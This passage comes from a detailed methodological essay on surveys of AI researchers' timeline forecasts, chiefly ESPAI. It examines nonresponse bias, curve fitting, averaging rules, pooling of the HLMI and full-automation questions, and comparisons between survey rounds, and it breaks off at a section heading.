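The same amount of bias can delay the forecast by much more than it can bring it forward, because the published HLMI curve flattens as it rises. According to Adamczewski's readings, the curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. If the true curve were 10 points lower, it would reach 50% when the published one reaches 60%. A straight line between the last two readings puts that in 2068, though the real date would be earlier because the curve rises faster early in that interval. If the true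 curve were 10 points higher, the date would move only to about 2041.

Inviting more people wouldn't reduce the error from nonresponse. It would only shrink the margin of error from random sampling, which is already at most 2.4 percentage points with 1,714 usable answers about HLMI.

Two later surveys of AI researchers had lower response rates. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a University College London survey that they believe is the largest of its kind. It took place in summer 2024 and, according to Tech Brew (2025), had 4,260 respondents. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. Dreksler and colleagues' survey on subjective experience reached 9,407 researchers, of whom 6.2% answered.

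| Survey | Response rate | Difference between respondents and nonrespondents that would shift an average by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conferences only | 65% | 28 points |
| Müller and Bostrom, all four groups | 31% | 14 points |
| ESPAI 2022 | 17% | 12 points |
| ESPAI 2023 | 15% | 12 points |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 6.2% | 11 points |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4% | 10 points |

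The last four rows are nearly the same. AI Impacts treats the London survey's 4% response rate as a weakness, but for a given difference between respondents and nonrespondents, the error at 4% is only about 13% larger than at 15%. A low rate would matter more if only the keenest people had replied, but we can't tell that from the rate alone.

AI Impacts' other objections are more serious, although they come from the organisation that ran the rival survey. It says the London team was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite, reported no attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

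ESPAI's response rate is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and about 10% was expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Dreksler and colleagues' experience suggests that a survey's length and its organisers' outreach make a difference. They wrote to authors from the same list and also paid $50, but got less than half of ESPAI's response rate. Their survey took a median of 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 16 for ESPAI, whose organisers also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

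### Why worst-case limits don't help

Calculating the most extreme results nonrespondents could have produced avoids having to guess what they think. The average for everyone invited would be 7.5% if all the nonrespondents had given HLMI no chance by 2047, and 92.5% if they had all been certain of it.

For the median there are no limits at all. Nonrespondents make up 85% of the people invited, so they could put the median anywhere without help from anyone who replied. If all of them expected HLMI next year, the median would be next year, and if all of them answered "never", the median would be never. This is true of any survey in which fewer than half the people reply. Above half, the respondents' answers start to limit the result:

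lowest possible median = respondents' quantile at (r − 0.5) / r

highest possible median = respondents' quantile at 0.5 / r

Among the groups discussed here, only Müller and Bostrom's AGI attendees pass this threshold. Because 65% of them replied, the median answer for all 111 attendees must lie between the 23rd and 77th percentiles of the replies.

The same method does work for people who start a survey but don't finish it, because there are far fewer of them. AI Impacts used it on the extinction questions. It supposed that the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the end, and that the least worried 5% of those remaining had skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, where the answer is still a 5% chance of extinction.

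Worst-case limits are useless for ESPAI's much larger group of nonrespondents, so the organisers had to look for evidence of how these people differ from respondents.

### Who replied in 2023

Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked them up in public sources. They compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

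People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. AI Impacts says women replied at 66% of the base rate (the response rate for everyone invited), but since that rate was 15%, the comparison with nonrespondents implies about 70%. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

A trait distorts the overall forecast only if it affects both who replies and what they answer, as region does. The paper applies the 84% to people in Asia, while AI Impacts applies it to people who studied there as undergraduates. The following estimate assumes it holds for the second group. Of the respondents whose HLMI forecasts the organisers could sort by region, 39% had studied in Asia. Correcting for their lower response rate raises that share to 46%. This group's forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone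 else's, so the correction would make the overall forecast about 0.8 years earlier (0.07 × 11). Even with the 44-year gap between Asia and North America in 2016, the shift would be only about three years.

The shortage of women has an even smaller effect. Women made up about one in ten of both respondents and nonrespondents, and correcting their share would raise it by four or five points. If women's average probability of HLMI by some year differed from men's by 20 points, the overall average would move by less than one point. The difference of opinion that Grace and colleagues report is about outcomes, with women expecting both extremely good and extremely bad results less often than men.

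Mitchell, who ignored an invitation, suspected that surveys like this attract more junior people because they have less email to answer. The citation figures are consistent with this. They don't show that it affected the forecast dates, but the citation analysis included too few people to rule that out. The shortage of people from industry is harder to dismiss. Most demographic traits had no significant association with the forecasts, but "industry" includes both a bank's data scientists and the staff of leading AI companies, who may know about models that the public hasn't seen.

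All these corrections adjust for differences between groups, such as having too few respondents from Asia, but they can't detect differences within a group. For example, Asian researchers who expect rapid progress might be more willing to reply than those who don't.

### Payments, reminders and vague invitations

Before the main survey in 2023, the organisers offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a randomly chosen 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The paper doesn't give either group's response rate.

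Payment brought in more people in this experiment, but whether it also reduces bias depends on what those extra people think. People who take part only for $50 presumably care less about the future of AI than people who take part for nothing, so they may resemble those who never reply. If the paid group gave later dates than the unpaid group, nonrespondents might well expect later dates still. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would test timing bias more directly than any demographic comparison, but each group contained only about 1,000 people, and perhaps 100 or fewer in each would have answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect.

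Reminders allow a similar comparison between early and late respondents. In 2022, 8% or 9% of people responded to the first invitations, and repeated reminders raised this to about 17%, so roughly half the respondents needed more than one request. If late respondents gave later dates than early ones, this would suggest that people who never answered might also have given later dates.

The organisers also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still learn more from the organisers' names and affiliations and from links to earlier surveys. In 2022 Katja Grace tried several combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. The response rates were similar, though Grace was changing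 other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't present this as a careful experiment.

Very few people saw the questions and then refused to answer. In 2023, 492 people, only 3% of the nonrespondents, opened the survey and left without answering anything. The rest never opened it. If all 492 would have given HLMI no chance by 2047, including them would lower the average from 50% to 42.5%, but it is hard to believe that they all held this view.

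In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. AI Impacts argues that more people would have stopped partway if objectionable questions were driving them away. This is reasonable for 2023 but weaker for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished.

Müller and Bostrom tried the most direct check, which was to pursue people who hadn't replied. They chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three gave in. The two highly cited authors put the 50% chance at 2025 on average, which was 25 years before their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave a date later than that group's median and earlier than its mean. (Müller and Bostrom's figures for this person are inconsistent, implying 2083 by one comparison and 2103 by the other.)

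Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected later dates, though they cautioned that the sample was tiny. But 25 of the 28 nonrespondents still refused, and the three who agreed may have been the least opposed to the survey, so the attempt provides almost no evidence about bias in either direction.

### People who reject the premise

Some researchers refuse to answer because they think the questions are misguided. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, had given a keynote at the philosophy conference. He told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Dreyfus thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all previous work in AI. Someone with that opinion would surely have given a very late date or none.

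Müller and Bostrom had foreseen that sceptics might not respond. Their letter asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, and the form included a "never" box. Some sceptics did take part. Seven of the 170 respondents (4%) ticked "never" for the 50% date, and 28 (16.5%) did so for the 90% date.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted in the room with wireless devices on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who voted, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. Voting in person may not explain why scepticism was more common than in Müller and Bostrom's emailed survey, because the vote took place six years earlier and simulating every aspect of human intelligence is more demanding than doing most professions.

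Some experts have also refused to take ESPAI. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the 2023 questions. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction, and that some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Other critics distrusted AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

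These complaints concern the questions about AI's effects. People answering the HLMI timing question don't have to assume that the machines will be built, and can answer 0% or "never". But the questions come in one survey, so when Dietterich turned down the ones about extinction, the organisers lost his HLMI forecast too.

Grace told the magazine that it was worth finding out whether most researchers see a risk of extinction, though not to the exclusion of everything else. On funding, AI Impacts replies that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would make little sense to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then bias the results for the funders' benefit. It accepts that some people don't respond because of their opinions but thinks there are few of them. The 2024 invitation included a link where people could explain why they were declining. Of the tens of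 thousands invited, 12 used it, and two of those wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts infers that perhaps 10% of nonrespondents have such motives, though it doubts the true share is that high and expects little effect on the results even if it is.

The effect on dates might be larger. Suppose that 10% of nonrespondents would give HLMI no chance in any year and that the others think as respondents do. The average probability for 2047 would then fall from 50% to about 46%, and the curve would reach 50% in the year when the published curve reaches about 55%. On a straight line between the published points for 2047 and 2110, that year is 2057, again as an upper limit. So a fairly small group of such sceptics could make the forecast date several years later. The two people who explained themselves in 2024 needn't belong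 to this group, because someone can dislike campaigns against AI and still expect HLMI soon.

### Evidence about extinction and evidence about dates

AI Impacts' published defence is mostly about extinction. Critics had suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part, and that this had inflated the median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. AI Impacts replies that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people would have had no strong reason to seek out the survey.

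This is a strong reply to that criticism, but the HLMI date needs a separate reply. The median extinction estimate is unusually hard to move because so many people answered exactly 5% that even the 45th percentile is 5%. The HLMI date comes from a curve that is fairly flat where it crosses 50%, so a few percentage points of bias can move the date by years.

The vague invitation also protects the result on extinction better than the result on timing. It did not mention extinction, but the phrase "the future of AI progress" revealed that the survey would ask about timing. A researcher who thought it pointless to forecast AI progress could therefore decide to ignore it. The invitation from Dreksler and colleagues revealed less, since it mentioned only that the survey was related to AI.

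Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts can't have produced most of the forecast by themselves. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50% to about 46%. The regional correction suggests that the published date is slightly too late.

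The London survey shows how easily people can mistake a difference in questions for a difference in respondents. The team asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not the main worry for most of them. This need not contradict ESPAI, since a person can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance. When Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents to rate eleven possible problems, the spread of false information came first, with 86% considering it worthy of substantial or extreme concern. The two sets of respondents may hold much the same views.

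Grace and colleagues break down the HLMI forecasts by region, time in the field, citations and venue, but not by how much thought respondents had given to the subject. They have published the anonymised data, so anyone could calculate the HLMI date for respondents who had barely considered the question before. If it were close to the published forecast of 2047, that would be evidence against the idea that people with a prior interest had shifted the forecast. A date decades later would suggest that the majority of invitees, who did not respond and are presumably even less interested, expect HLMI after 2047.

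## From three answers per person to one published date

In 2023, ESPAI's organisers asked 2,752 people a total of 17,793 timing questions. Each complete answer paired three years with three probabilities. The analysts cleaned the answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get the published dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. Most of this procedure dates from the 2016 round.

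### Cleaning the answers

Grace and colleagues list how many answers they removed and why:

| Reason for removal | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall as the years go on | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, and the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No usable probability | 6 | 21 |
| No usable year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Total | 219 of 5,218 (4%) | 1,356 of 17,793 (8%) |

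A cumulative probability can't fall over time, so removing answers that fall is easy to defend. The second rule takes more judgment, because someone who answers 20%, 30% and 50% may mean them as cumulative probabilities.

Fixed-years respondents expect HLMI later than fixed-probabilities respondents do, so removing more answers from one group than the other could shift the forecast. The effect in 2023 was probably small, because the HLMI forecast includes 875 people from the fixed-probabilities form and 837 from the fixed-years form, which gives the groups nearly equal weight.

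The analysts also converted answers that looked like calendar years. If a question asked for a number of years and someone typed 2033, they subtracted 2023 and recorded 10. They did this for every number between 2000 and 3000, so if a respondent meant 2,500 years, they would have recorded 477. That hardly matters for a forecast of this century, since either answer puts the event far beyond it.

In the 2023 data, "never" counts as 100 million years, and in the 2022 data it counts as the longest time any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 results were insensitive to the exact number. One would expect this from averaging the curves' probabilities for each year, because a person who answers "never" to all three questions gets a curve that stays at practically 0% for thousands of years, whether "never" means one million years or 100 million.

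But if someone answers "never" only for the 90% point, the next step overrides that answer. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50, and says the chance will never reach 90%. The analysts fit a type of curve that always rises to 100% eventually, so if it passes through the first two points, it reaches 90% after about a century.

### Fitting a curve to three points

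Analysts draw a curve through each respondent's answers, which gives that person a probability for every year. Respondents never see these curves. Analysts need them because the two answer forms supply different points, which can't be averaged directly. The curves also let analysts compare survey rounds, since "20 years ahead" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

ESPAI uses the gamma distribution. Its cumulative curve is:

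F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. The analysts can adjust only k, which sets the curve's shape, and θ, which stretches or compresses it along the time axis.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points but not, in general, through three. The ratio between a person's 50% and 10% years determines k, and the 50% year then determines θ. Together, k and θ determine the year when the curve reaches 90%.

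The median HLMI answers in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years, which a gamma curve fits well. A curve fitted to only the first two points reaches 90% after about 52 years. Someone who answered 5, 20 and 150 years would get the same curve from the first two points, but it would put the probability at year 150 above 99.9%, where the respondent said 90%.

When no curve fits all three points, the analysts choose the one with the smallest total error. ESPAI measures the error by adding up squared differences:

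squared error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability at each point and qᵢ is the curve's. Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln(qᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − qᵢ)]

Squared error and log loss treat the ends of the curve very differently. One respondent in Adamczewski's examples gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1, while the curve's were about 7,000 to 1, or 777 times higher. Under squared error, this is a miss of 10 percentage points, no worse than a curve that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Log loss penalises it more than 25 times as heavily as the miss from 50% to 60%.

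This also explains a pattern that Adamczewski noticed in the worst fits on the fixed-probabilities form. The curve often matches two points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. A curve can't rise above 100%, so overshooting the 90% point adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. Undershooting the 10% point adds no more than that, because the curve can't fall below 0%. A bad miss at 50% can add 25 times as much, so the fitting procedure keeps the curve close to the middle point even if it then misses one of the ends.

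About 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor by this standard. Yet when Adamczewski replaced squared error with log loss, the average curve hardly changed. It also changed little with other families of curve, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma, and with "flexible" curves that Adamczewski had developed to pass through all three points exactly.

Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small but points out that most of the fits were acceptable. Averaging the curves' heights probably helps too. At the 90% point a curve can be at most 10 percentage points too high, so if 15% of the curves had the largest possible error in the same year, the average would rise by only 1.5 points. Errors can be larger between the points, but some curves will be too high where others are too low.

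Anyone can repeat these comparisons with tadamcz's *espai*, the public repository that holds Adamczewski's code and the survey data. Users choose the question, answer form, curve family and error measure. With the earlier code, they had to run notebooks by hand in an undocumented order.

### Averaging people who disagree

The choice of averaging rule matters more. Consider five invented respondents who give these probabilities for HLMI:

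| Respondent | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Ben | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Chloe | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Dev | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Eva | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| **Mean** | **32%** | **50%** | **69%** |
| **Median** | **15%** | **50%** | **85%** |

Both rules give 50% in 2060, but the mean is higher than the median in 2040 and lower in 2100. Most of the group think HLMI is unlikely by 2040, but Ana and Ben's higher answers raise the mean. Most think it is likely by 2100, but Eva's answer of 5% lowers the mean. If she changed that answer to 60%, the mean would rise from 69% to 80% and the median would stay at 85%.

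Adamczewski found the same crossing pattern in the 2023 answers for HLMI, FAOL and all four named occupations, with the median curve starting below the mean curve and later overtaking it. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities while a minority gave high ones. By 2500 most fitted curves were close to 100%, but a group of sceptics still held the mean down, which is why ESPAI's mean curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

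The mean can be read as the forecast of someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which. Such a person should be very uncertain when the respondents disagree, so the mean curve is wide. The median describes the middle of the group and ignores how far away the other answers are. It gives a narrower forecast, which is an advantage only if the extreme answers should be ignored.

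Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly because a few very distant dates dominate the mean. On the fixed-probabilities form in 2023, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. A single answer of a million years among 875 people would account for most of that mean. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Three people typing "never" could account for nearly all of that mean.

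Müller and Bostrom limited this problem by making 5000 the latest year respondents could choose, though they could also tick "never". Even so, if one of their 170 respondents had switched from 2040 to 5000, the mean would have moved by about 17 years.

Using the median avoids the choice between averaging years and averaging probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that the median of the years and the median of the probabilities always give the same curve, but hadn't written down a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2060 is at least 50% exactly when more than half the people give at least a 50% chance by 2060. Those people's 50% years are 2060 or earlier, so the median year is too. The same reasoning works for any other year and probability.

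Some forecasters recommend a different rule, the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

G = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

combined probability = G / (1 + G)

The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it responds to differences between small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasters says 1% and 10%, and another pair says 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary means are almost equal, at 5.5% and 5.05%, although the lower forecast in the second pair is a tenth of that in the first. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

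The rule fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%. Eva's 0% for 2040 corresponds to odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the combined forecast 0% whatever the other four people answer. Ana's 100% for 2100 corresponds to infinite odds and makes the combined forecast 100%. If one person answered 0% and another 100% for the same year, the combined forecast would be undefined.

ESPAI respondents often give such answers. On the fixed-years form, at least half the people asked about FAOL gave 0% for ten years ahead, and at least 15% gave 0% for 50 years ahead. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer treats the values as equal, even when the respondent typed neither.

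Analysts can make the calculation work by replacing the most extreme probabilities with milder ones (winsorising), but the result depends heavily on the replacement values. Changing Eva's 0% for 2040 to 1% gives the five respondents a combined probability of 18%, while changing it to 0.01% gives 8%. Adamczewski considered the method too subjective for a headline result.

For HLMI and FAOL, ESPAI's ordinary mean was roughly equal to the geometric mean of odds with every forecast below about 10% treated as 10% and every forecast above about 90% treated as 90%. Adamczewski finds this hard to reconcile with a survey that asks half its respondents for the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance.

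### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski's preferred forecast pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, uses the flexible curves and takes the median:

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows use the original method with Adamczewski's new code. The HLMI date matches the one Grace and colleagues published, but the FAOL date is 2110 instead of their 2116. Adamczewski doesn't explain the discrepancy. The difference in probability is small because the FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, and more slowly towards the end.

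The last row changes both the question and the method, so it doesn't show how much each contributes, but the published readings allow a rough estimate. Weighting the two questions equally and keeping the mean would put the pooled curve at 65% in 2110, halfway between 80% and 50%. A straight line from its 2051 value to that point reaches 50% in about 2080, though the real crossing would probably be somewhat earlier because both curves flatten as they rise. This is close to Adamczewski's 2073, so pooling by itself accounts for most of the shift in the 50% date.

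The averaging rule hardly matters to a planner who looks only at the 50% year, but it matters a good deal to one who wants to know when full automation will be very likely. The pooled median reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the mean curve for either question alone, whereas a pooled mean curve at 65% in 2110 would need many more years to get there. The median is earlier because it removes the influence of the sceptics who delay the mean.

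Adamczewski reports high confidence in the flexible curves (which make little difference), moderate confidence in pooling and very low confidence in the median. The stated reason for choosing the median is convenience, since it gives the same answer for years and probabilities. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says the reanalysis introduces several improvements. The organisation plans to use the code for future rounds, which is a good reason to check which averaging rule produced the next published date before comparing it with 2047.

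Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2047, but the word "median" is confusing here. The date is the median of the averaged curve, the year in which that curve reaches 50%. The median researcher's own answer on the fixed-probabilities form was 20 years, or 2043.

### Whether to pool tasks and occupations

The case for pooling starts from how people use the results. AI Impacts stressed in its summary of the 2023 survey that the two questions "got very different answers", and the paper's abstract gives both dates. But when Adamczewski checked the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the preprint, six of the seven articles that gave a date reported only the one for HLMI.

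Seven is a small sample, but the imbalance is probably not an accident. If the six authors who reported a single date had each chosen it by coin toss, the chance of all six picking HLMI would be 1 in 64. They may have picked it because the abstract mentions it first and "high-level machine intelligence" sounds closer to what most writers on advanced AI are discussing, rather than to make AI sound imminent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) introduces the HLMI question as "of particular interest" and follows its date from one round to the next.

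Readers of such articles learn the earlier date and may never hear that a very similar question produced a date that was 69 years later. Adamczewski thinks it is futile to hope that readers will remember both dates, and would rather give them a single number that reflects all the answers.

The objection is that the single date may not be a forecast of anything. If respondents took the questions about tasks and occupations to describe different events, averaging their answers combines forecasts of two events. The average, 2073, would then not be the year by which either event has a 50% chance of happening, and an official who planned around it would be preparing for neither.

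The weights are also a choice. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal influence. Otherwise, HLMI would have made up 69% of the pool and the date would have been earlier. Equal weighting is reasonable if the questions are two wordings of one event, since the number of people who happened to get each wording isn't evidence of which is better.

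Adamczewski replies that the original analysts already pool answers that disagree. They publish a single HLMI date, 2047, although the fixed-probabilities form gives 17 years and the fixed-years form gives 34. (The combined figure is 24 years rather than the midpoint of 25.5 because the analysts average the curves' probabilities for each year.) Anyone who objects in principle to averaging across wordings should also object to the 2047 date.

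This is a fair point against treating 2047 as researchers' raw opinion, but the answer forms ask about exactly the same event, whereas nobody has established that respondents see the questions about tasks and occupations as asking about the same event. It makes sense to pool the answer forms, and to treat a figure that pools tasks with occupations as a supplement to the two separate dates.

Pooling doesn't end selective quotation either. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Adamczewski's pooled results. Its title is true for readers who had heard only 2047, but the same results would show readers who had heard only 2116 that experts' timelines are shorter than they had been told. Authors can prevent both impressions by giving the HLMI and FAOL dates together in one sentence of about 20 words.

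### The precision of the average and the spread of opinion

ESPAI's charts show a band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The analysts calculate it by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random sample from the survey's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the average curve each time. In 2016 they did this 10,000 times. The band covers the middle 95% of the resulting probabilities for each year.

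The band therefore shows how much the average might have changed if a different set of similar people had happened to respond, not how widely respondents' views vary. On the fixed-years form in 2023, the mean probability of HLMI within 40 years was 54.6%. With 837 respondents, a 95% interval for that mean extends at most about 3.4 percentage points either way, from 51% to 58%, while the middle 70% of answers ran from 10% to 95%.

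A larger sample narrows the first range but not the second. The number of usable HLMI answers rose from 461 in 2022 to 1,714 in 2023. That increase alone would make the band about half as wide. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the thinner band does not mean respondents' predictions had converged.

Their milestone charts show another range, from the year the average curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. This range reflects both disagreement among the experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

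| Range | What it measures | Effect of four times as many respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | How precisely the survey has measured the average | Half as wide |
| Middle half of individual curves | Disagreement between respondents | About the same |
| 25% to 75% years on the average curve | Disagreement and personal uncertainty together | About the same |

Of the proposed changes, Adamczewski is most confident about replacing the confidence interval on the main chart with a band showing the middle half of the individual curves. A band containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost the whole chart. In the pooled forecast, the median probability of full automation reaches 80% in 2103, but the middle half of the probabilities for that year runs from 25% to 100%, so a quarter of the curves give it a chance of 25% or less.

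Some of this spread comes from the survey itself, because the pool combines two events and two answer forms, and each combination produces different dates. A chart of answers about one event in one form would show more clearly how far researchers disagree. The confidence interval, by contrast, understates the uncertainty because it covers only chance in who took part, not nonresponse bias or the effects of wording.

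## Comparing surveys taken in different years

ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. The date for FAOL moved 28 years later in 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. An obvious explanation is that researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, for example, takes the 2023 change as a sign that ChatGPT's success surprised the experts as much as everyone else.

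ESPAI's forecast can change between rounds without anyone changing their mind. The organisers contact a new list of authors each time, and the new respondents may hold different views from the old ones. The organisers may also have reworded a question or calculated the date differently. Respondents count in years from the survey, so the same answer gives a later date in each round.

### The moving calendar

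On the fixed-years form, "20 years from now" meant 2036 in the 2016 survey, 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey. An answer of "20 years" on the form that asks for a number of years refers to the same dates. If researchers gave identical answers in every survey, the published date would therefore move one year later for every year that passed.

| 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
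| HLMI, date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, years away | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| FAOL, date | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| FAOL, years away | 120 | 142 | 93 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a forecast date of 2059 for HLMI, 37 years away, and called the forecast about eight years shorter than in 2016. Grace and colleagues later gave the date as 2060 but kept the 37 years. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date therefore moved one or two years earlier, depending on the publication, while the forecast time until HLMI fell by about eight years.

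Both comparisons use a slightly wrong baseline. Suppose a researcher learned nothing between two surveys except that HLMI hadn't arrived. That person should drop the years that have passed and rescale the rest of the curve, where s is the year of the new survey:

F_new(t) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

The 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, a rise of about 1.1 percentage points a year. At that rate, the chance by 2022 would have been about 7%. Rescaling the forecast to account for the event not having happened by 2022 moves the 10% date to about 2030 and the 50% date to about 2064. The 2022 round gave 2029 and 2060, so researchers expected slightly faster progress than before, if their views had changed at all. With only 461 usable answers, chance could have moved the 2022 round's date by three or four years.

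The survey date matters most for events that people expect soon. Of the 18 narrow tasks that ESPAI has asked about since 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in the recent rounds than in the first. That count is poor evidence of growing pessimism, or of any other opinion about AI progress, because Grace and colleagues kept every task in the survey, including any that AI might already have mastered, and their fitted curves can't put any probability before the survey date. If respondents in 2016 expected AI to master a task by 2020, the 2022 survey had to give a later date, even if every new respondent thought AI could already do it. The 2016 forecasts for poker were early enough for this to be a real problem.

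The 2022 and 2023 surveys were a year apart. If experts had expected the same wait in both, their forecast dates would have been a year later in 2023. The dates were earlier, so the passage of time can't explain the change, and the expected wait fell by about a year more than the dates did.

### Thirteen years, 48 years and one year

The forecast times to HLMI and FAOL fell by almost the same proportion, about 35%, though by very different numbers of years. The time to a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL.

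Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) rose by about the same amount in probability. Linear interpolation between the published 10% and 50% dates gives 2022 forecasts of about 33% for HLMI by 2047 and about 33% for FAOL by 2116. In the 2023 survey, both were 50%. The actual rises were probably smaller than 17 points, because these curves tend to flatten as they rise. The FAOL date moved much further because its curve is much flatter, so its 48-year shift doesn't show that researchers changed their views about jobs more than about tasks.

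Forecasts for narrow tasks moved less than the HLMI forecast. For the 32 tasks worded identically in both rounds, the 50% date came 1.0 years earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. However, most of these tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had little room to move earlier. A task whose date moved from 2030 to 2029 went from eight years away in the 2022 survey to six years away in the 2023 survey, a reduction of a quarter. The task forecasts therefore support a general shift towards earlier dates, but a weaker and less uniform one than the HLMI date suggests.

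(Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.0 years for these shifts and a standard error of 0.18. Treating the 32 tasks as independent would give 0.35, so they presumably calculated the error another way. The average shift is well above zero on either figure.)

From 2016 to 2022, by contrast, the forecast date for HLMI came 18% closer and the date for FAOL moved 18% further away. Respondents also gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople in the recent rounds than in 2016, but an earlier date for AI researchers. A general change of mind about the speed of AI can't explain movements in opposite directions. The 28-year rise in the FAOL date corresponds to a fall of only about 10 percentage points in the forecast chance of FAOL by 2136.

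The raw answers show no comparable pessimism over the whole period. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median times to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, and 40, 70 and 100 years in 2023. (AI Impacts' page on the 2016 survey gives 90 years for the 50% figure.) Most of the change was in the 90% date, which moved 93 years earlier, from 2216 to 2123, while the 10% date moved only three years, from 2066 to 2063.

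### Testing whether the fall was chance

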